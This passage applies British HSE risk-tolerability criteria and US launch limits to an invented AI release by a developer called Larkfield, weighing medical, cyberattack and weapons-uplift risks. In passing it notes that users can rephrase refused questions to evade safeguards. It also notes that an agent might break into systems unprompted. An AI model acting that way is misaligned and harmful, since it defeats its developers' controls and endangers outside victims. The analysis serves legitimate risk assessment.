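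HSE treats a risk below one in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between that level and the upper limit, a risk may be tolerable in return for benefits if whoever creates it keeps it as low as reasonably practicable. Calling a risk "tolerable" is a judgment about what society will live with. This judgment substitutes for consent because, as HSE explains, it does not mean everyone would agree to the risk.

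For a major industrial site, HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 people or more is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this figure on the case of Canvey Island, on the Thames, where many people lived near hazardous industrial plants. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers decided that the risk was barely tolerable after improvements. HSE describes its criteria as guidelines and warns that this one may not suit very different risks, such as a dam bursting.

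HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, advised inspectors of chemical sites. It extended the figure to accidents of other sizes by assuming that the highest tolerable frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths. Since 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01, the limit for an accident that kills *N* people is 0.01/*N* a year. For 10,000 deaths, the limit is one in a million a year.

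### An invented release

The following example is invented, including its figures. A developer called Larkfield, with $30 billion in assets, plans to offer a model to 20 million users for one year. The model will run only on Larkfield's own computers. Larkfield published a frank risk report two weeks before the planned release, and no government body has to approve the release.

| | Bad medical advice | Cyberattacks by users | Weapons uplift |
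|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm in the year | 20 deaths | 200 extra successful attacks, $100 million in losses and 1 death | 0.01 deaths (a one-in-a-million chance of 10,000) |
| Who bears it | 18 of the dead would be users and 2 would be people they asked about | Owners of the attacked systems and people who depend on them | Anyone within the weapon's reach |
| Does consent cover it? | Yes for informed users, and sometimes for their children | No | No |
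| Substitute justification | A parent's authority over a child's care | A fair share of the benefits and protection, if Larkfield provides them | None without democratic authorization |
| Who authorized it? | The users, for themselves | Nobody outside Larkfield | Nobody outside Larkfield |
| Who could pay? | Larkfield | Larkfield, but most victims couldn't prove their cases | Larkfield, for less than a third of the harm |

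Medical advice causes by far the most expected deaths, 2,000 times as many as the weapon, yet it is the easiest of these risks to justify because a user with chest pain can call a doctor instead. For her consent to count, Larkfield should tell her, when she asks her question, how often the model gets health questions wrong, much as a rocket company has to disclose its vehicle's safety record. A father asking about his toddler's fever can accept a small risk for the child if using the model is a reasonable way to look after him, but a man asking about his elderly neighbor's pills can't accept that risk for her. Larkfield could reduce this problem by having the model ask who the patient is and refer users to a pharmacist for questions about other people's doses.

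Suppose criminals use the model in 10,000 attempted cyberattacks, and it raises their success rate from 3 to 5 percent, so 500 attacks succeed instead of 300. The extra 200 attacks cost an average of $500,000 each, and one is expected to kill a patient at a group of badly defended hospitals that together serve 500,000 people. Each of those people faces a two-in-a-million chance of death, which is far below HSE's limit for the public but above the level it regards as broadly acceptable.

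HSE would therefore expect Larkfield to take any reasonably practicable precaution. Suppose Larkfield could halve the extra attacks by spending $60 million to help hospitals and small businesses repair their systems. That would prevent $50 million in losses and half an expected death. HSE lets a company refuse a precaution only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and $60 million is not grossly disproportionate to this one. HSE also expects simple, inexpensive precautions even when the average risk is low. In the late 1990s, gas killed only about one person in 1.5 million a year in Great Britain, but HSE still took firm action against landlords who skipped simple safety checks.

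Larkfield could easily pay for $100 million in losses, but it might never have to. The model caused only 40 percent of the successful attacks, so individual victims probably couldn't prove that it caused theirs. A fund that paid all 500 victims 40 percent of their losses would cost 500 × $500,000 × 0.4 = $100 million, which equals the harm the model caused. Larkfield's proposal gives the hospitals' patients neither the repairs nor the fund, and the release would be much easier to defend if an accountable regulator required both.

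The weapons risk comes to 0.01 expected deaths, which is 100 times the limit for a rocket launch even before counting the injured. It equals the limit implied by HSE's withdrawn guidance. That guidance set the broadly acceptable level, at which British inspectors would usually have stopped asking a chemical site for more precautions, 100 times lower. For an event that kills 10,000 people, that level is a chance of one in 100 million a year, or 0.0001 expected deaths a year. The American limit for a single launch is the same figure.

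Limits on individual risk don't help here. If the victims could be anyone in the world, each of 8 billion people has a one-in-800-billion chance of dying, which is below any of these limits.

If courts valued each death at $10 million, the attack would cause $100 billion in harm, and Larkfield could pay at most 30% of it. Insurance at the $500 million launch maximum would cover another 0.5%. Nobody answerable to the people exposed has made a decision about this risk, so the release fails the authorization checklist before the assessor considers the quality of the evidence.

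As proposed, the release is not legitimate, because users can't have the model without exposing outsiders to its risks. Larkfield could instead release a version that refuses dangerous biology questions and ask for public authorization before offering one that answers them. The assessor would then have to estimate how well the refusals work.

### If the probability is wrong by a factor of 1,000

| Chance of 10,000 deaths | Expected deaths | Compared with the launch limit | Compared with HSE's extended limit | Verdict |
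|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 100,000 times | 1,000 times | Refuse, whatever the benefits |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 100 times | Equal | Hold until an accountable body decides |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.00001 | One-tenth | One-thousandth | Could proceed if an independent body confirms the estimate |

At 1 in 1,000, the attack would be five times as likely as HSE's limit for an accident that kills only 50 people. At 1 in a billion, the risk is so small that the household whose water supply is endangered may have no claim against it, though the household still has a claim about cyberattacks.

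Larkfield can't rely on the low estimate just because it believes it. Suppose it thinks the chance is 1 in a billion but admits a probability *q* that the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The expected deaths are then about 10*q* + 0.00001. To keep that below 0.0001, *q* must be less than about 9 in a million, so Larkfield has to be more than 99.999 percent sure that the true figure isn't 1 in 1,000. The existing uplift evidence, a laboratory trial with older models and some small exercises on paper, can't support that much confidence.

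A clean record wouldn't help much either. To be 95 percent confident from experience alone that the chance of an attack is below one in a million, we would need about 3 million similar releases without one.

The launch rule about the severity of a failure would still apply even if the probability were one in a billion. That rule requires a rocket operator to have a way to end the flight at a threshold of 0.001 casualties, and an attack that kills 10,000 people is ten million times worse. Larkfield can switch off its model, which might stop a cyberattack in progress but would not stop a weapons builder who has already copied the model's answers.

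### Where the spaceflight comparison fails

A launch operator can map the danger in advance. It has to tell the public which areas should contain the debris from a normal flight, and it can clear a beach or wait for the wind to change. Larkfield can't map the danger from a weapon or warn a particular town to stay indoors. Many of the people under an American rocket can also vote for the government that the FAA answers to, while most people within reach of an epidemic can't.

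Rocket operators have better evidence than Larkfield, which has no comparable attacks to check its estimate against. Rocket engines fail often enough for engineers to count the failures, and physics helps them predict where the pieces will fall. The Code of Federal Regulations requires an operator's analysis to use accurate data, be statistically valid, and give results at least as cautious as those from past mishaps and tests. An operator that can't show that a launch meets the limit may not launch. Applying that rule to every chatbot would block many harmless products, but it is reasonable for a model that might help someone kill thousands.

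An attacker can choose the most crowded street, rephrase a question that the model has refused, or learn a trick from somebody else, whereas falling rocket debris lands regardless of who is below. If a new way around the safeguards triples the number of capable people who try, the danger roughly triples even though the model hasn't changed, whereas publishing an article about a rocket doesn't make it more likely to explode.

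A launch also ends within minutes or hours, while Larkfield's release lasts a year. A hundred launches, each at the limit, would together carry 0.01 expected casualties, the same as Larkfield's weapons risk. But if Larkfield counted each day's service as a separate release, each would carry 0.01/365, or about 0.00003, and fall below the limit. A numerical limit for AI would have to cover a model's whole period of use, and preferably all of a developer's models together.

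### Common mistakes and their signs

| Mistake | How it shows in a written assessment |
|---|---|
| Counting users' acceptance as the public's | The entry on consent to the weapons risk cites 20 million accepted terms of service |
| Treating publication as permission | The entry for who authorized the risk gives the date of Larkfield's report but names no decision-maker |
| Reading official silence as approval | The assessment says no agency objected, without saying whether any agency could have refused |
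| Adding unlike risks together | A single total of about 21 expected deaths, 95 percent of them from medical advice, hides the weapon |
| Checking only each person's odds | The assessment calls a one-in-800-billion risk negligible and never mentions 10,000 deaths |
| Borrowing a limit without its unit | A yearly risk passes a limit for one launch after somebody divides it by 365 |
| Giving one probability with no range | The verdict depends on one in a million, and no line considers 1 in 1,000 |
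| Confusing wealth with compensation | Larkfield's $30 billion appears beside the cyberattacks, with no estimate of how many victims could prove their cases |
| Treating payment as permission | An insurance policy appears as the answer to who authorized the risk |

A risk the assessor never listed is harder to notice. Larkfield's three risks don't include an agent that breaks into somebody's system without being told to, because Larkfield tested what users might do with the model and not what the model might do by itself. A hospital's IT manager would probably have asked about that, so the assessor should show the list to a few likely victims before filling in the rest of the table.
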